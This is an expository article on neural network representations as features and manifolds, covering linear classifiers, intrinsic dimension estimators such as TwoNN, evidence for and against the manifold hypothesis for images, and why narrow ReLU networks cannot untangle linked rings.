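# Decomposing neural network representations into features: independence, low dimension and the manifold picture of classification

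## Representations, features and manifolds

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another, layer by layer. To train it for a task such as telling cats from dogs, its builders show it many examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its answers are mostly right. The finished network may work very well, but nobody wrote the rules it follows, and a person can learn almost nothing by reading its internal numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is one attempt to find out how such networks work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

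Researchers usually start by breaking a layer's activity into features, which are properties of the input that the layer encodes, such as "dog snout" or "day of the week". They can then study the features one at a time, working out what activates each one and what it does later in the network. A more geometrical approach, which some computer-vision researchers already used in the 1990s, is to treat each input as a point in space and study the shape that many such points form together. Both approaches need a little geometry, most of it elementary.

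### Points, directions and hyperplanes

An activation vector is the list of numbers that a layer produces for one input. It is also called the layer's representation of that input. Two numbers give a point on a sheet of paper, and three give a point in a room. Longer lists also give points, in spaces that nobody can picture. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a small language model with a layer of 512 units, or neurons, so each of that layer's activation vectors is a point in a 512-dimensional space. A raw image is a vector too. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a set of Stanford course slides by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), shows a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels flattened into 3,072 numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The space with one axis for each of those numbers is called pixel space.

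A direction is an arrow of length one that starts at the origin. Each neuron's axis is a direction, but most directions combine many neurons. A point's projection onto a direction is how far the point lies along it, calculated by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the products. For the point (3, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), the projection is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6.

In a space of n dimensions, the points whose projection onto a given direction equals a given number form a hyperplane, a flat set of n − 1 dimensions. In two dimensions this is a straight line, and in three it is a flat sheet. A hyperplane cuts the space into two sides, which makes it useful for classification.

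Li and colleagues work through a classifier small enough to check by hand. The image has four pixels, with values 56, 231, 24 and 2, and the classes are cat, dog and ship. Each class has one weight per pixel and a constant called the bias. To get a class's score, multiply each pixel value by its weight, add the results, and then add the bias. The cat weights are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 with a bias of 1.1, which gives −96.8. Dog gets 437.9 and ship gets 60.75 (the slide shows 61.95 because it omits the ship's bias of −1.2). The predicted class is the one with the highest score, in this case dog.

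The hyperplanes appear when two scores tie. Subtract the cat score from the dog score, set the difference to zero, and the result is

1.3x₁ + 1.8x₂ + 2.0x₃ − 2.0x₄ + 2.1 = 0,

where x₁ to x₄ are the four pixel values. That is a hyperplane in four-dimensional space, with dog ahead of cat on one side and cat ahead of dog on the other. Three classes make three such pairs and ten classes make 45. A class owns the region in which it beats every rival.

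The last layer of a deep image classifier computes the same sums, but on the previous layer's activation vector instead of raw pixels, so it can only separate classes with flat cuts. Some arrangements of points can't be separated this way. Li and colleagues list a few, including a class that forms a ring with everything else inside and outside it. If the raw data look like that, the earlier layers have to move the points before the last layer can separate the classes.

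### What counts as a manifold

A manifold is a space that looks flat close up and has the same number of dimensions everywhere. *Manifold learning* (Meila and Zhang, 2023) introduces manifolds as a generalisation of curves and surfaces. In its formal definition, every point has a neighbourhood connected by a smooth two-way map, called a chart, to a patch of ordinary d-dimensional space.

A circle is a one-dimensional manifold because a short enough arc of it is equivalent to a piece of straight line, and one number locates a point on the arc. A sphere (the surface, without the inside) is a two-dimensional manifold because a small patch of it is nearly a flat sheet, which is why a town map works on a round Earth. No single flat map covers the whole globe without a tear or a repeat, but a manifold only needs enough local maps to cover it together.

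Two crossing lines are not a manifold, because of the single point where they cross. Around every other point the figure looks like a piece of line, but around the crossing it looks like a plus sign, however far one zooms in. A plus sign cannot be bent into a line segment, because removing its middle point leaves four pieces, while removing the middle point of a segment leaves two.

Insisting on the strict definition of a manifold sounds pedantic, as Rieck partly concedes in *‘What is a Manifold?’, Redux*, but the word has become so common in machine learning that people use it almost as a synonym for "data". Rieck's non-examples include two spheres that share a single point, and a circle and a sphere taken together as one data set, which fails because its dimension is one in some places and two in others. Such data sets may still be manifolds in parts. For example, removing the shared point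 from the two spheres leaves a manifold.

The ambient dimension of a manifold is the number of coordinates in the surrounding space, while its intrinsic dimension is the number needed to locate a point on the manifold. The ambient dimension is known from the start, but the intrinsic dimension must be inferred from a sample of points (*A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, 2025). Rieck gives the simple example of 1,000 points on a circle in the plane, with 998 zeros added to each pair of coordinates. The points then lie in a 1,000-dimensional space, but a single angle is still enough to locate each of them.

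Meila and Zhang give a less artificial example. An ethanol molecule has nine atoms with three coordinates each, so 27 numbers describe its configuration. But most of its motion is the rotation of two groups of atoms relative to the middle of the molecule, and 50,000 recorded configurations lie close to a torus, a surface shaped like a doughnut's skin, on which two angles specify a position.

### A cup on a turntable

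A fixed camera photographs a cup on a turntable, lit by one lamp whose brightness can change. The cup has a handle and a picture printed around it, so it looks different from every angle. Each photograph has 128 by 128 grey pixels, or 16,384 numbers, so the ambient dimension is 16,384. Only the angle of the turntable and the brightness of the lamp change, so two numbers determine the whole photograph and the intrinsic dimension is 2.

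Leave the lamp alone and turn the cup. A small turn changes the photograph slightly, which moves the point in pixel space a short way. After a full turn the photograph is the first one again, so the point has traced a closed curve. Next, leave the cup alone and turn up the lamp. If the camera responds in proportion to the light, twice the light doubles every pixel, and the point moves straight away from the origin, which is the all-black photograph. Every angle at every brightness together gives a surface, something like a lampshade, with the black photograph at the place where its sides would meet. (The lamp has to stay on. With no light all angles give the same black picture, and the angle is lost.)

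When a cup with a picture printed on it makes a full turn, its photographs trace a closed curve. A plain cup without a handle looks the same throughout the turn, so the curve shrinks to a point. Beaudett, Liang and Srivastava (2025), in *Investigating Image Manifolds of 3D Objects*, used a set of prisms to study this kind of symmetry. A ten-sided prism looks the same after a tenth of a turn, so a full turn traces the same small loop ten times.

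Murase and Nayar ran nearly the same experiment thirty years ago in *Visual Learning and Recognition of 3-D Objects from Appearance* (1995). They put objects on a motorised turntable and photographed each one at 90 angles under five directions of light, which gave 450 images per object. They divided overall brightness out of every image, so the two things that varied were the object's angle and the direction of the light. They then projected the images onto the few directions in which the set varied most. The projected points for each object lay along a closed curve when the light was fixed, and on a surface when the light moved as well. To identify a new photograph, the program found the nearest surface, which gave the object, and the nearest point on it, which gave the angle. In a test on four objects that look very alike from some sides, the program recognised the object in nearly all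 of 1,080 new photographs once it kept ten directions, and its estimate of the angle was off by half a degree on average. Murase and Nayar also warned that the surfaces of different objects can intersect where the objects look alike, or even intertwine.

The average of a photograph with the handle on the left and one with the handle on the right lies halfway between them, but it is a double exposure that no position of the turntable produces, so the curve is not straight. Meila and Zhang similarly observe that most configurations of ethanol on the straight line between two possible ones are physically impossible, so it makes sense to measure distance along the manifold.

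This bending brings in a third count, the embedding dimension, which is easy to confuse with the intrinsic dimension. As *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (2021) uses the term, it is the number of dimensions of the surrounding space that the manifold spreads over. A ring always has intrinsic dimension one, but its embedding dimension depends on how much it twists. Image curves twist a good deal. When Beaudett and colleagues turned computer models of cars, furniture and other objects about a single axis, they judged eight dimensions enough to roughly preserve the distances between the images. For the full range of rotations, which takes three numbers to describe, they chose 32. So one number gives the position of the cup on its turntable, but the photographs do not lie along one direction.

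### Two descriptions of the same points

When a network processes the cup photographs, each one produces an activation vector in a middle layer. There are two ways to describe these vectors.

One is to write each vector as a sum of separate features. In the notation of Bricken and colleagues,

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Here x is the activation vector, b is a constant vector, each d is the direction for one feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. The cup's vector might combine a "cup" direction with some "handle" and a little "bright". The word "feature" is often used for several different things. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) calls the pattern in the input the feature, the direction that encodes it the feature vector, and its strength for a given input the feature activation. Researchers often find the directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small extra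 network that learns a large dictionary of them.

People who decompose a layer into features hope to explain individual representations, including which properties are present, what each contributes to the output, and what would happen if one were stronger. Individual neurons are poor units for this because one neuron can respond to unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues cite a neuron in an image model that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. They also argue that people can understand large networks only if some such decomposition exists. The space of possible activations grows exponentially with the size of the model, and they see no way to search it unless it breaks into "independent components, each of which we can understand on its own".

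The other description uses surfaces in the layer's space. The vectors for all the cup photographs form one surface, those for all photographs of a certain bowl form another, and so on. The surface for everything in one class is called a class manifold. If only one property varies, such as the cup's angle, the vectors trace out a feature manifold for that property. In the usual account, given in a textbook chapter published by Manning, each layer maps one manifold to another, and by the end a flat surface should be able to separate the classes. This description is meant to explain how a network that separates classes with a flat surface in its last step can tell cups from bowls at every angle and in any lighting.

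There is no need to choose between discrete features and continuous manifolds. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a language model counts characters, treats them as sometimes equivalent accounts of the same mechanism. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) calls for a change of emphasis "from a dictionary of concepts to a geometry of representations".

Studying features one at a time depends on two assumptions. The low-dimension assumption is that a few numbers are enough to give the value of any one feature. In the strictest version, each feature has a single direction, and its value is its strength along that direction. The independence assumption, which has several precise definitions, is that features do not depend on one another, so what a researcher learns about one still holds whatever values the others take.

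If the network represented the cup's angle and the lamp setting independently, a researcher could work out how it responds to every combination of ninety angles and five lamp settings from 94 photographs instead of 450. The researcher would photograph the cup at all ninety angles under one setting, then at a single angle under each of the other four.

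## The manifold hypothesis for natural images

The cup photographs lie on a two-dimensional surface because the photographer changed only two things, the angle and the lamp. Nobody has a list of everything that varies among the photographs on the internet. The manifold hypothesis is the conjecture that a modest number of continuously varying quantities still accounts for nearly all the differences between natural images. In the version given by Konz and Mazurowski (2024) in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, images with n pixel values lie approximately on a d-dimensional manifold in n-dimensional space, where d is much smaller than n.

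People who argue about the manifold hypothesis sometimes have different versions in mind. The strictest version puts every natural image exactly on one manifold, while a looser one lets images lie a short distance from it. In *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013) make the looser version precise by requiring the mean squared distance from a randomly drawn image to the nearest point of the manifold to be below a small threshold ε.

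Either way the dimension is the same everywhere, which seems wrong even for handwritten digits, since an 8 can vary in more ways than a 1. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, Caterini and colleagues, 2022) proposes that images lie on several separate manifolds, which may have different dimensions. Separate pieces of the same dimension already count as one manifold, so the hypothesis is new only because it lets the dimensions differ. *CW Complex Hypothesis for Image Data* (Wang and Wang, 2024) also lets pieces of different dimensions join, as in a flag on a thin pole, where a two-dimensional cloth is attached to a one-dimensional line. Topologists call such an object a CW complex and its lower-dimensional parts its skeletons.

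*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives two informal arguments that made the hypothesis popular, both taken from a textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville. The first is that random pixels almost never make a picture. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values with 256 possible levels each, which allows about 10 to the power 7,398 images, and nearly all of them look like static. The second is that every natural image has close neighbours that are also natural images, because slightly raising a photograph's brightness or contrast produces another one.

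Neither argument gets all the way to a low dimension. A tiny cube inside a large one takes up almost none of the volume and still has full dimension, so natural images could be very rare without being low-dimensional. The small changes show that the set of images has at least a few dimensions and put no upper limit on the number. Vandermeulen, Tai and Aragam (2024), in *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation*, give a better reason. Neighbouring pixels usually have nearly equal values, so a plot of one against the other hugs a diagonal line, and thousands of near-equalities like this leave far fewer directions in which images vary much. (Pixels far apart are closer to independent, which pulls the other way.)

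### Estimating the dimension from neighbours

Most estimates of the intrinsic dimension d rely on how fast volume grows with distance. In d dimensions, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 2^d, so the number of data points around a given point rises faster with distance when d is larger. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TwoNN, a method that uses this growth to estimate d from only two distances per point, r₁ to its nearest neighbour and r₂ to its second nearest.

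Suppose the points are scattered at random over the manifold, and that the patch around any one of them is small enough to be nearly flat and to have a constant density of points. Pick a point whose second neighbour is at distance r₂. Its first neighbour is somewhere inside the ball of radius r₂, and with constant density it is equally likely to be anywhere in that ball. The ratio μ = r₂/r₁ is greater than some number m exactly when the first neighbour falls within the smaller ball of radius r₂/m. That ball has a fraction (1/m)^d of the larger one's volume, so

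P(μ > m) = m^(−d), and therefore P(μ ≤ m) = 1 − m^(−d).

The density has dropped out, so it can differ from one part of the data to another as long as it is steady within each small patch. Taking logarithms gives P(log μ > t) = e^(−dt). This is an exponential distribution, whose mean is 1/d, and so

d ≈ 1 / (mean of log μ).

If the mean log ratio over a set of images is 0.05, the second neighbour is typically about 5 per cent farther away than the first, and the estimated dimension is 1/0.05 = 20. The mean would be 0.5 on a surface and 1 on a curve.

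Facco and colleagues fit a straight line to the sorted ratios instead of averaging their logarithms directly, and they drop the largest tenth because a few huge ratios can ruin the result. For a 20-dimensional test set with many extreme points, their estimate was 6.05 with every point included and 22.16 after trimming. An older method, by Levina and Bickel, uses the nearest k neighbours and averages the logarithms of the k-th distance divided by each shorter one. TwoNN is the k = 2 case of this method, as Schulte and Rügamer (2026) point out in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*. A larger k gives a steadier estimate, but it includes more distant neighbours, and the manifold may bend and the density may change over that distance.

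With too few samples, the estimate is usually too low. The distance to the nearest of N points shrinks roughly like N^(−1/d), so halving it in 20 dimensions takes about a million times as many points. With any realistic number of images, the nearest neighbours are so far away that the balls around a point extend past the edge of the data. If points are spread evenly through a 20-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, for example, about 88 per cent of them lie within 0.05 of a face, because only 0.9^20 of the volume is farther in. Part of each larger ball around such a point lies outside the cube, where there are no points, so the number of points in the ball grows more slowly than r^d. A lower-dimensional set would show the same slow growth, so the formula gives too low a dimension. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, a 2026 paper that uses TwoNN, therefore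 treats its estimates as lower bounds. Schulte and Rügamer show that the shortfall grows drastically as the true dimension rises.

Estimates can also be too high. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) tested TwoNN on 500 slightly noisy points from spheres of known dimension in a 32-dimensional space. The estimates were about 2 to 18 times too high, with 18.7 for a circle, whose true dimension is 1. *IdEst* (2026) describes another failure, which occurs when points are evenly spaced along a curve. Apart from the end points, each point's two nearest neighbours are equally far away, so the ratio of their distances is 1 and its logarithm is 0. For 200 evenly spaced points on a straight line, only the two end points have nonzero logarithms, and the averaging formula gives a dimension of about 144.

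Methods for estimating intrinsic dimension can also disagree on the same images. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* tested eight of them on 698 pictures of a sculpted face. The expected dimension is 3, two for the camera position and one for the light. Six methods gave estimates between 3.5 and 5.9, and the other two gave 10 and 26. For handwritten 1s, which are expected to have a dimension between 8 and 11, the estimates ranged from 8 to 85.

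### From small patches to whole photographs

Some elegant evidence for the hypothesis comes from squares of only 3 by 3 pixels. As Ghrist describes in *Barcodes*, Mumford, Lee and Pedersen took 4,167 photographs of outdoor scenes, cut 5,000 random squares from each, and kept the 20% with the most contrast. They then subtracted each square's average brightness and rescaled its contrast, which reduced the data from nine dimensions to seven and put every square on a seven-dimensional sphere.

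The squares appear to fill the whole sphere, but some regions are denser than others. Carlsson, Ishkhanov and colleagues (2007) studied the densest regions in *On the Local Behavior of Spaces of Natural Images* using persistent homology. This method links all points closer than a given distance and records which loops and cavities last as that distance grows. One selection of the densest quarter of the squares contained a single lasting loop, made of squares with a light side and a dark side. The edge between the two sides rotates through a full circle as one moves around the loop. A finer measure of density revealed two more loops of squares with three stripes, horizontal in one loop and vertical in the other. All three loops fit on a Klein bottle, a closed two-dimensional surface with no inside or outside.

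Two numbers roughly describe the most common kinds of high-contrast 3 by 3 patch. This result covers only the dense core of these patches, and Ghrist stresses that the full set is not sharply concentrated at all. Photographs are also much larger than 3 by 3 patches, so the result may not carry over to them.

Pope and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of whole images in seven standard data sets. They used the Levina–Bickel method, with a later correction to the averaging, and 3, 5, 10 and 20 neighbours. The estimates were between 7 and 13 for the MNIST handwritten digits and between 13 and 26 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. For ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection, they were between 26 and 43, although each image consists of 150,528 numbers.

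Nobody knows the true dimension of ImageNet, so they checked the method on images whose dimension they could limit. They generated pictures of basenjis (a breed of dog) with a generative network, a program that turns a list of 128 random numbers into a picture. If all but ten of the inputs are fixed at zero, the set of pictures can't have more than ten dimensions, because the network's operations never raise the dimension. With 10,000 pictures and five neighbours, the estimates were as follows.

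| Inputs left free | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated dimension | 1.7 | 4.1 | 9.3 | 15.7 | 23.5 | 28.7 | 28.5 |

The method's estimates are close to the number of free inputs up to 16. Beyond that they fall below it, and they are about the same for 64 inputs as for 128. Some of the gap may be real, because the number of free inputs is only an upper limit on the true dimension, but a shortage of samples would also produce a ceiling near 30. The ImageNet estimate used a far larger set to search for neighbours, which should raise the ceiling, but it is still reasonable to read 43 as "at least about 43".

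The method did worse in a second test in the same paper, where Pope and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 images. This forces the dimension up to at least that of the noise, but the estimate was only 27.6 with 256-dimensional noise and 196.6 with 2,560-dimensional noise (again with five neighbours). They attribute the underestimates to a lack of samples. A low estimate on tens of thousands of images is therefore compatible with a true dimension ten times as high, at least when the extra dimensions carry only small variations.

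### Dimension and the number of examples

The dimension d affects how many examples a network needs. In the theory that Konz and Mazurowski use, the test error of a network that fits its training data perfectly shrinks roughly as N^(−1/d), where N is the number of training images. Halving the error then takes 2^d times as many images, which is about a million times as many for d = 20 and more than anyone could collect for d = 3,072. Since networks do learn from small colour images, defenders of the hypothesis infer that d must be far below the number of pixels.

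Pope and colleagues used an image generator to test how the dimension of the data affects the number of training images a classifier needs. They trained classifiers to tell generated basenjis from generated beagles, leaving 16, 32, 64 or 128 of the generator's inputs free. The higher the dimension, the more training images a classifier needed to reach a given error. When they kept 128 inputs free and resized the pictures to widths from 16 to 256 pixels, the number of images needed hardly changed. Real data sets with higher estimated dimension also generally needed more training images, though some of the error curves crossed when there were few examples.

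Radiology is an exception to the tendency for lower-dimensional data to be easier to learn. In *The Intrinsic Manifolds of Radiological Images and their Role in Deep Learning*, Konz, Gu and colleagues (2022) estimated the dimension of seven sets of X-rays and other scans and found lower values than for most natural images. One set of knee X-rays had dimension 13, yet it was harder for networks to learn than ImageNet, which had dimension 43. Konz and Mazurowski later traced part of the difference to how similar images with different labels can be, since a small tumour changes very few pixels. Dimension is evidently one of several influences on learning, so successful learning is only weak evidence for any particular d.

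### One manifold, several, or pieces glued together

Brown and colleagues tested two predictions. If images lie on separate manifolds, there should be gaps between the manifolds, and the manifolds should differ in dimension.

The evidence for gaps in the data relies on a fact about generative networks. A network that turns one connected cloud of random inputs into images, without jumps, can only produce a connected set of images. If the real data come in separate pieces, the network has to fill the space between them with images such as shapes halfway between a 2 and an 8. One network per class should then do better than one network for all classes. Both options had the same computing budget and were scored on how far the generated images were from real ones, with lower scores better. With one network per class, the score improved from 19.1 to 13.5 on MNIST and from 146.7 to 133.3 on CIFAR-10.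 Splitting the images at random instead of by class made both scores worse, so the gain didn't come from having more networks. But on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the random split did slightly better than the split by class. On CIFAR-100 the split by class did much worse than a single network, perhaps because each class has few images. The method also can't distinguish a real gap from a thin connecting region that contains almost no images.

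The evidence for the second prediction was stronger. Brown and colleagues estimated the dimension of each class separately, and the estimates varied widely within every data set except SVHN. This fits the picture in the next section, where each class has its own manifold.

Wang and Wang argue that the dimension of image data can vary even within a class. They made 50,000 small images that each contain a rectangle and a disk. One number sets the size and position of the rectangle, and another does the same for the disk, so the images form a two-dimensional surface where both numbers affect the picture. When one shape hides the other or slides out of the frame, only one number has an effect, and 27 per cent of the images lay along curves for this reason. Ordinary photographs offer many similar cases. The shape of a beard matters only in portraits that include one, and the details of a school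 bus are lost when it is so far away that it takes up only a few yellow pixels.

The test on real images compares the scatter of the local estimates with the scatter expected on an evenly sampled manifold. At a single point, the method averages k − 1 logarithms. On such a manifold, each logarithm behaves like an independent exponential variable with mean 1/d, so the average has variance 1/(d²(k − 1)). This variance times k − 1, divided by the squared mean, is 1 for any d. With k = 100, random points on ellipsoids gave about 1, and the rectangle-and-disk images gave 17.25. Every class tested from six standard image data sets was clearly above 1.

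However, the calculation assumes that the density stays constant out to the hundredth neighbour. The ImageNet classes had 1,000 images each, so each neighbourhood covered a tenth of its class. A single manifold with very uneven density would probably also score above 1.

Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*. They trained a network to estimate the probability of any given image, using ImageNet pictures at 64 by 64 pixels. Two networks trained on separate sets of images gave nearly the same probabilities. Guth and colleagues report that the dimension of the neighbourhood around an image varies substantially with what the image shows, contrary to the usual assumption of one low-dimensional manifold. If they are right, a single figure such as 43 for ImageNet is an average over regions that may have very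 different dimensions.

### What the estimates measure

Dimension estimates from raw pixels continue to be low. *3L-D* (2026), which presents a data set of video frames filmed at light levels from daylight to near darkness, concludes that the clean images lie on a low-dimensional manifold. The estimated dimension was lower than for standard image collections, which the paper attributes to the similarity of successive frames. A frame's two nearest neighbours may often be the frames just before and after it, in which case the estimate partly reflects that the images come from a video sequence.

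Schulte and Rügamer raise a more basic objection. Almost every standard layer can stretch distances by at most a fixed factor, and they prove that such a map can lower the dimension of the data but can't raise it. Yet many studies find that the estimated dimension rises through the early layers and falls later. Schulte and Rügamer see the same rise in three language models, and in an image classifier when they take ImageNet classes one at a time. Since the true dimension can't have risen, the estimates must be wrong, and the error must vary between layers, so it doesn't cancel out when layers are compared.

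The theorem uses the strict dimension d, measured in smaller and smaller balls around a point, whereas an estimate from real data depends on the distances between neighbouring data points. If a layer magnifies a variation that was too small to affect the estimate in the pixels, the estimate may rise even though d hasn't changed. The estimates would then reflect how many directions matter at a given distance, and be much less informative about d itself.

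The same distinction is needed to answer an old objection about noise. Every camera adds a small random error to every pixel. If these errors are independent, real photographs spread slightly in all n directions, and their strict dimension is n. So the exact versions of the hypothesis fail for raw photographs, and its defenders can claim only that photographs lie near a manifold.

To limit the effect of noise, Facco and colleagues suggest estimating the dimension on samples of different sizes and looking for a range where the estimate stays level. Smaller samples have neighbours that are farther apart, and once that distance is much larger than the width of the noise, the noise has little effect on the estimate. They tested this on 50,000 points on a plane with slight noise in 20 other directions. Samples of about 1,000 points gave the correct dimension, 2, and larger samples gave higher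 estimates. For handwritten 2s, the estimate was level at 13.4 for samples of 300 to 500 images. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) gets a similar effect without discarding data, by comparing more distant neighbours.

This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the claim because the dimension now depends on a choice of scale. Small samples make the estimate too low, and large samples make it too high by including the noise again.

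### Making the hypothesis refutable

Without further conditions, no data could refute the manifold hypothesis. A single smooth curve, which is a one-dimensional manifold, can pass through any finite set of images if it is long and winding enough. Even if every possible image were equally likely, a curve wound tightly enough would come close to all of them.

Fefferman and colleagues rule this out by requiring the manifold's volume (for a curve, its length) to be at most V and its reach to be at least τ. The reach is the largest distance within which every point has a single nearest point on the manifold. A circle of radius 1 has reach 1, because its centre is equally far from every point of the circle. A curve with sharp bends, or one whose coils pass close to each other, has a small reach.

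With d, V, τ and the threshold ε fixed, their algorithm takes random samples and returns one of two answers. One is that a manifold of dimension d fits the data to within Cε, with volume at most CV and reach at least τ/C, where C is a constant that depends only on d. The other is that no manifold of dimension d fits to within ε/C with volume at most V/C and reach at least Cτ. Both can be true at once, in which case either answer is correct. The algorithm returns a correct answer with a probability that the user sets in advance.

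The number of samples the test needs doesn't depend on the number of pixels, but it grows with V/τ^d. The number of arithmetic steps grows exponentially with V/τ^d multiplied by the number of samples. For a volume V of 1, a reach τ of 0.1 and a dimension d of 20, V/τ^d is 10^20. The test gives the hypothesis a definite meaning, but at the dimensions that people report for photographs, nobody could collect enough images to run it.

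## Tangled classes and how network layers separate them

Two classes of images can each be low-dimensional even when no hyperplane separates them. In the usual account, the class manifolds are folded around one another in pixel space, and the network's layers gradually unfold them, a process called untangling.

The idea comes from research on vision in the brain. DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, imagined a world with only two faces, Joe's and Sam's. Like the photographs of the cup, the images of each face form a curved surface. They computed parts of both surfaces from models of faces, with 14,400 pixels per image and only mild changes in pose, position, size and lighting. They judged the surfaces hopelessly tangled, like two sheets of paper crumpled together. The sheets never touch, so each image still determines whose face it is, but no plane can separate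 the sheets.

DiCarlo and Cox based their claim that the brain undoes the tangle on recordings from about 200 neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, the last stage of the main pathway for recognising objects. A linear classifier, which can make only flat cuts, could identify an object's category from these neurons despite changes in position and size. More powerful classifiers did little better, and linear ones failed on a simulated population of the same size from the first cortical stage. This is good evidence that the categories are untangled by the last stage. The pictures of Joe's and Sam's surfaces lying flat and apart are weaker evidence, because DiCarlo and Cox simulated those neurons and chose their responses. They also said that nobody knew how the brain does the untangling. *Toward a computational theory of manifold untangling* describes a later version of the hypothesis,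 in which each local group of neurons makes its output less tangled than its input.

A surface could become easy to separate by shrinking to a point, so that every view of Joe gives the same response. It could also flatten into a sheet in which one direction still represents pose. DiCarlo and Cox prefer the sheet, because inferotemporal neurons respond to changes in position, and an animal needs to know which way a face is turned as well as whose it is.

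Olah (2014), in *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology*, made a similar case for artificial networks, using ones small enough to draw. In the simplest example, each input is a single number. Class A is the interval from −1/3 to 1/3, and class B has two parts, from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1. A flat cut on a line is a single point, and no point separates the classes because B lies on both sides of A. A layer of two neurons solves this. The first, with output h₁, switches on when the input exceeds −1/2, and the second, with output h₂, switches on when it exceeds 1/2. In the plane with coordinates (h₁, h₂), the left part of B goes to about (0, 0), A to about (1, 0) and the right part of B to about (1, 1). The layer has bent the line, with A at the corner, so the straight cut h₁ − h₂ = 1/2 separates the classes.

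### Curved, linked and overlapping classes

People use "tangled" for at least three different arrangements. In the mildest, the boundary between the classes is curved, but smoothly and reversibly bending the space would straighten it, as with two spirals wound around each other in the plane. Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022), in *The Effect of Manifold Entanglement and Intrinsic Dimensionality on Learning*, measure this kind of tangling by the number of connected flat pieces needed to build the boundary. They trained networks on spirals with different amounts of winding and added intrinsic dimensions to the data. Winding affected the number of training examples needed much more than dimension did. Extra dimensions hardly mattered for loosely wound spirals but mattered a good deal for tightly wound ones.

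Kienitz and colleagues also ranked four standard image collections by how badly a linear classifier separates two similar classes, such as cats and dogs. The order matched Pope and colleagues' ranking by intrinsic dimension. Some of the difficulty that dimension seems to explain may therefore come from tangling.

Linked classes are harder to separate. A surface such as a tube around one ring can separate two interlocked rings in three-dimensional space, but no reversible bending of the space turns that tube into a flat sheet with one ring on each side.

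Overlapping classes share some points. DiCarlo and Cox mention that different objects can produce exactly the same image on the retina when they are mostly hidden or seen from an extreme angle. No network of any size can separate such classes, because it always gives the same output for the same input. At best it can choose the more likely class for a shared point. In *Topology of deep neural networks*, Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020) think that classes in real data sets often overlap in this way, which is one reason they ran most of their experiments on artificial data.

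### Why a narrow network fails on linked rings

Ren and Lim (2026), in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, proved that some networks cannot separate linked classes however many layers they have. Their main example is a network with three neurons in every layer. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a constant vector, and then applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. The two classes are the rings

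X = (cos t, sin t, 0) and Y = (0, 1 + cos s, sin s),

where t and s run from 0 to 2π. X lies flat around the origin, and Y stands upright and passes through the centre of X. Topologists call this pair the Hopf link.

The linking number counts how many times one closed curve winds through another. Take a point x on the first ring and a point y on the second, and note the direction from y to x. As the two points run through all their combinations, this direction moves over a sphere, and the linking number is the net number of times it covers the sphere. Gauss's formula for it is

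link(X, Y) = (1/4π) ∮∮ (x − y) · (dx × dy) / |x − y|³,

where 4π is the area of a sphere of radius one. For simple curves it is easier to count how often one ring passes through a disc that fills the other, with passages in opposite directions cancelling. Y meets the plane of X at (0, 2, 0), which is outside the disc, and at (0, 0, 0), which is its centre. That makes one passage, so the linking number is 1 or −1, depending on which way round one travels along the rings.

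If the rings move and bend gradually without touching each other, the linking number can only change gradually. It is always a whole number, so it can't change at all.

If a plane separates two closed curves, each can shrink to a point on its own side without meeting the other. The direction from one point to the other is then fixed and covers none of the sphere, so the linking number is zero. The linking number stays the same as long as the curves do not meet, so it was also zero before they shrank. A network therefore has to change the rings' linking number from ±1 to 0 before a plane can separate them.

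An invertible matrix can't unlink the rings. It can rotate, stretch, shear or reflect the space, but it never merges points, and a reflection only flips the sign of the linking number. Adding a constant vector shifts both rings by the same amount.

ReLU is harder to deal with because it does merge points. Ren and Lim slide every point x in a straight line towards ReLU(x), so that after a fraction t of the way it has reached (1 − t)x + t·ReLU(x). Take a point x on one ring and a point y on the other. They differ in at least one coordinate, say xᵢ < yᵢ. ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so ReLU(xᵢ) ≤ ReLU(yᵢ), and therefore

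(1 − t)xᵢ + t·ReLU(xᵢ) < (1 − t)yᵢ + t·ReLU(yᵢ) for every t below 1.

So the points can't meet before the end of the slide. They may meet at the end, but then members of both classes have the same representation, and no later layer can tell them apart. If they don't meet, the linking number doesn't change.

The last possibility is a matrix that loses rank and so flattens the space along some direction v. If the flattened rings did not touch, no line parallel to v could meet both rings, because the matrix sends each such line to a single point. Y could then slide any distance along v without hitting X. Far enough away, a plane would separate the rings and their linking number would be zero. But sliding without contact can't change the linking number, so the flattened rings must touch.

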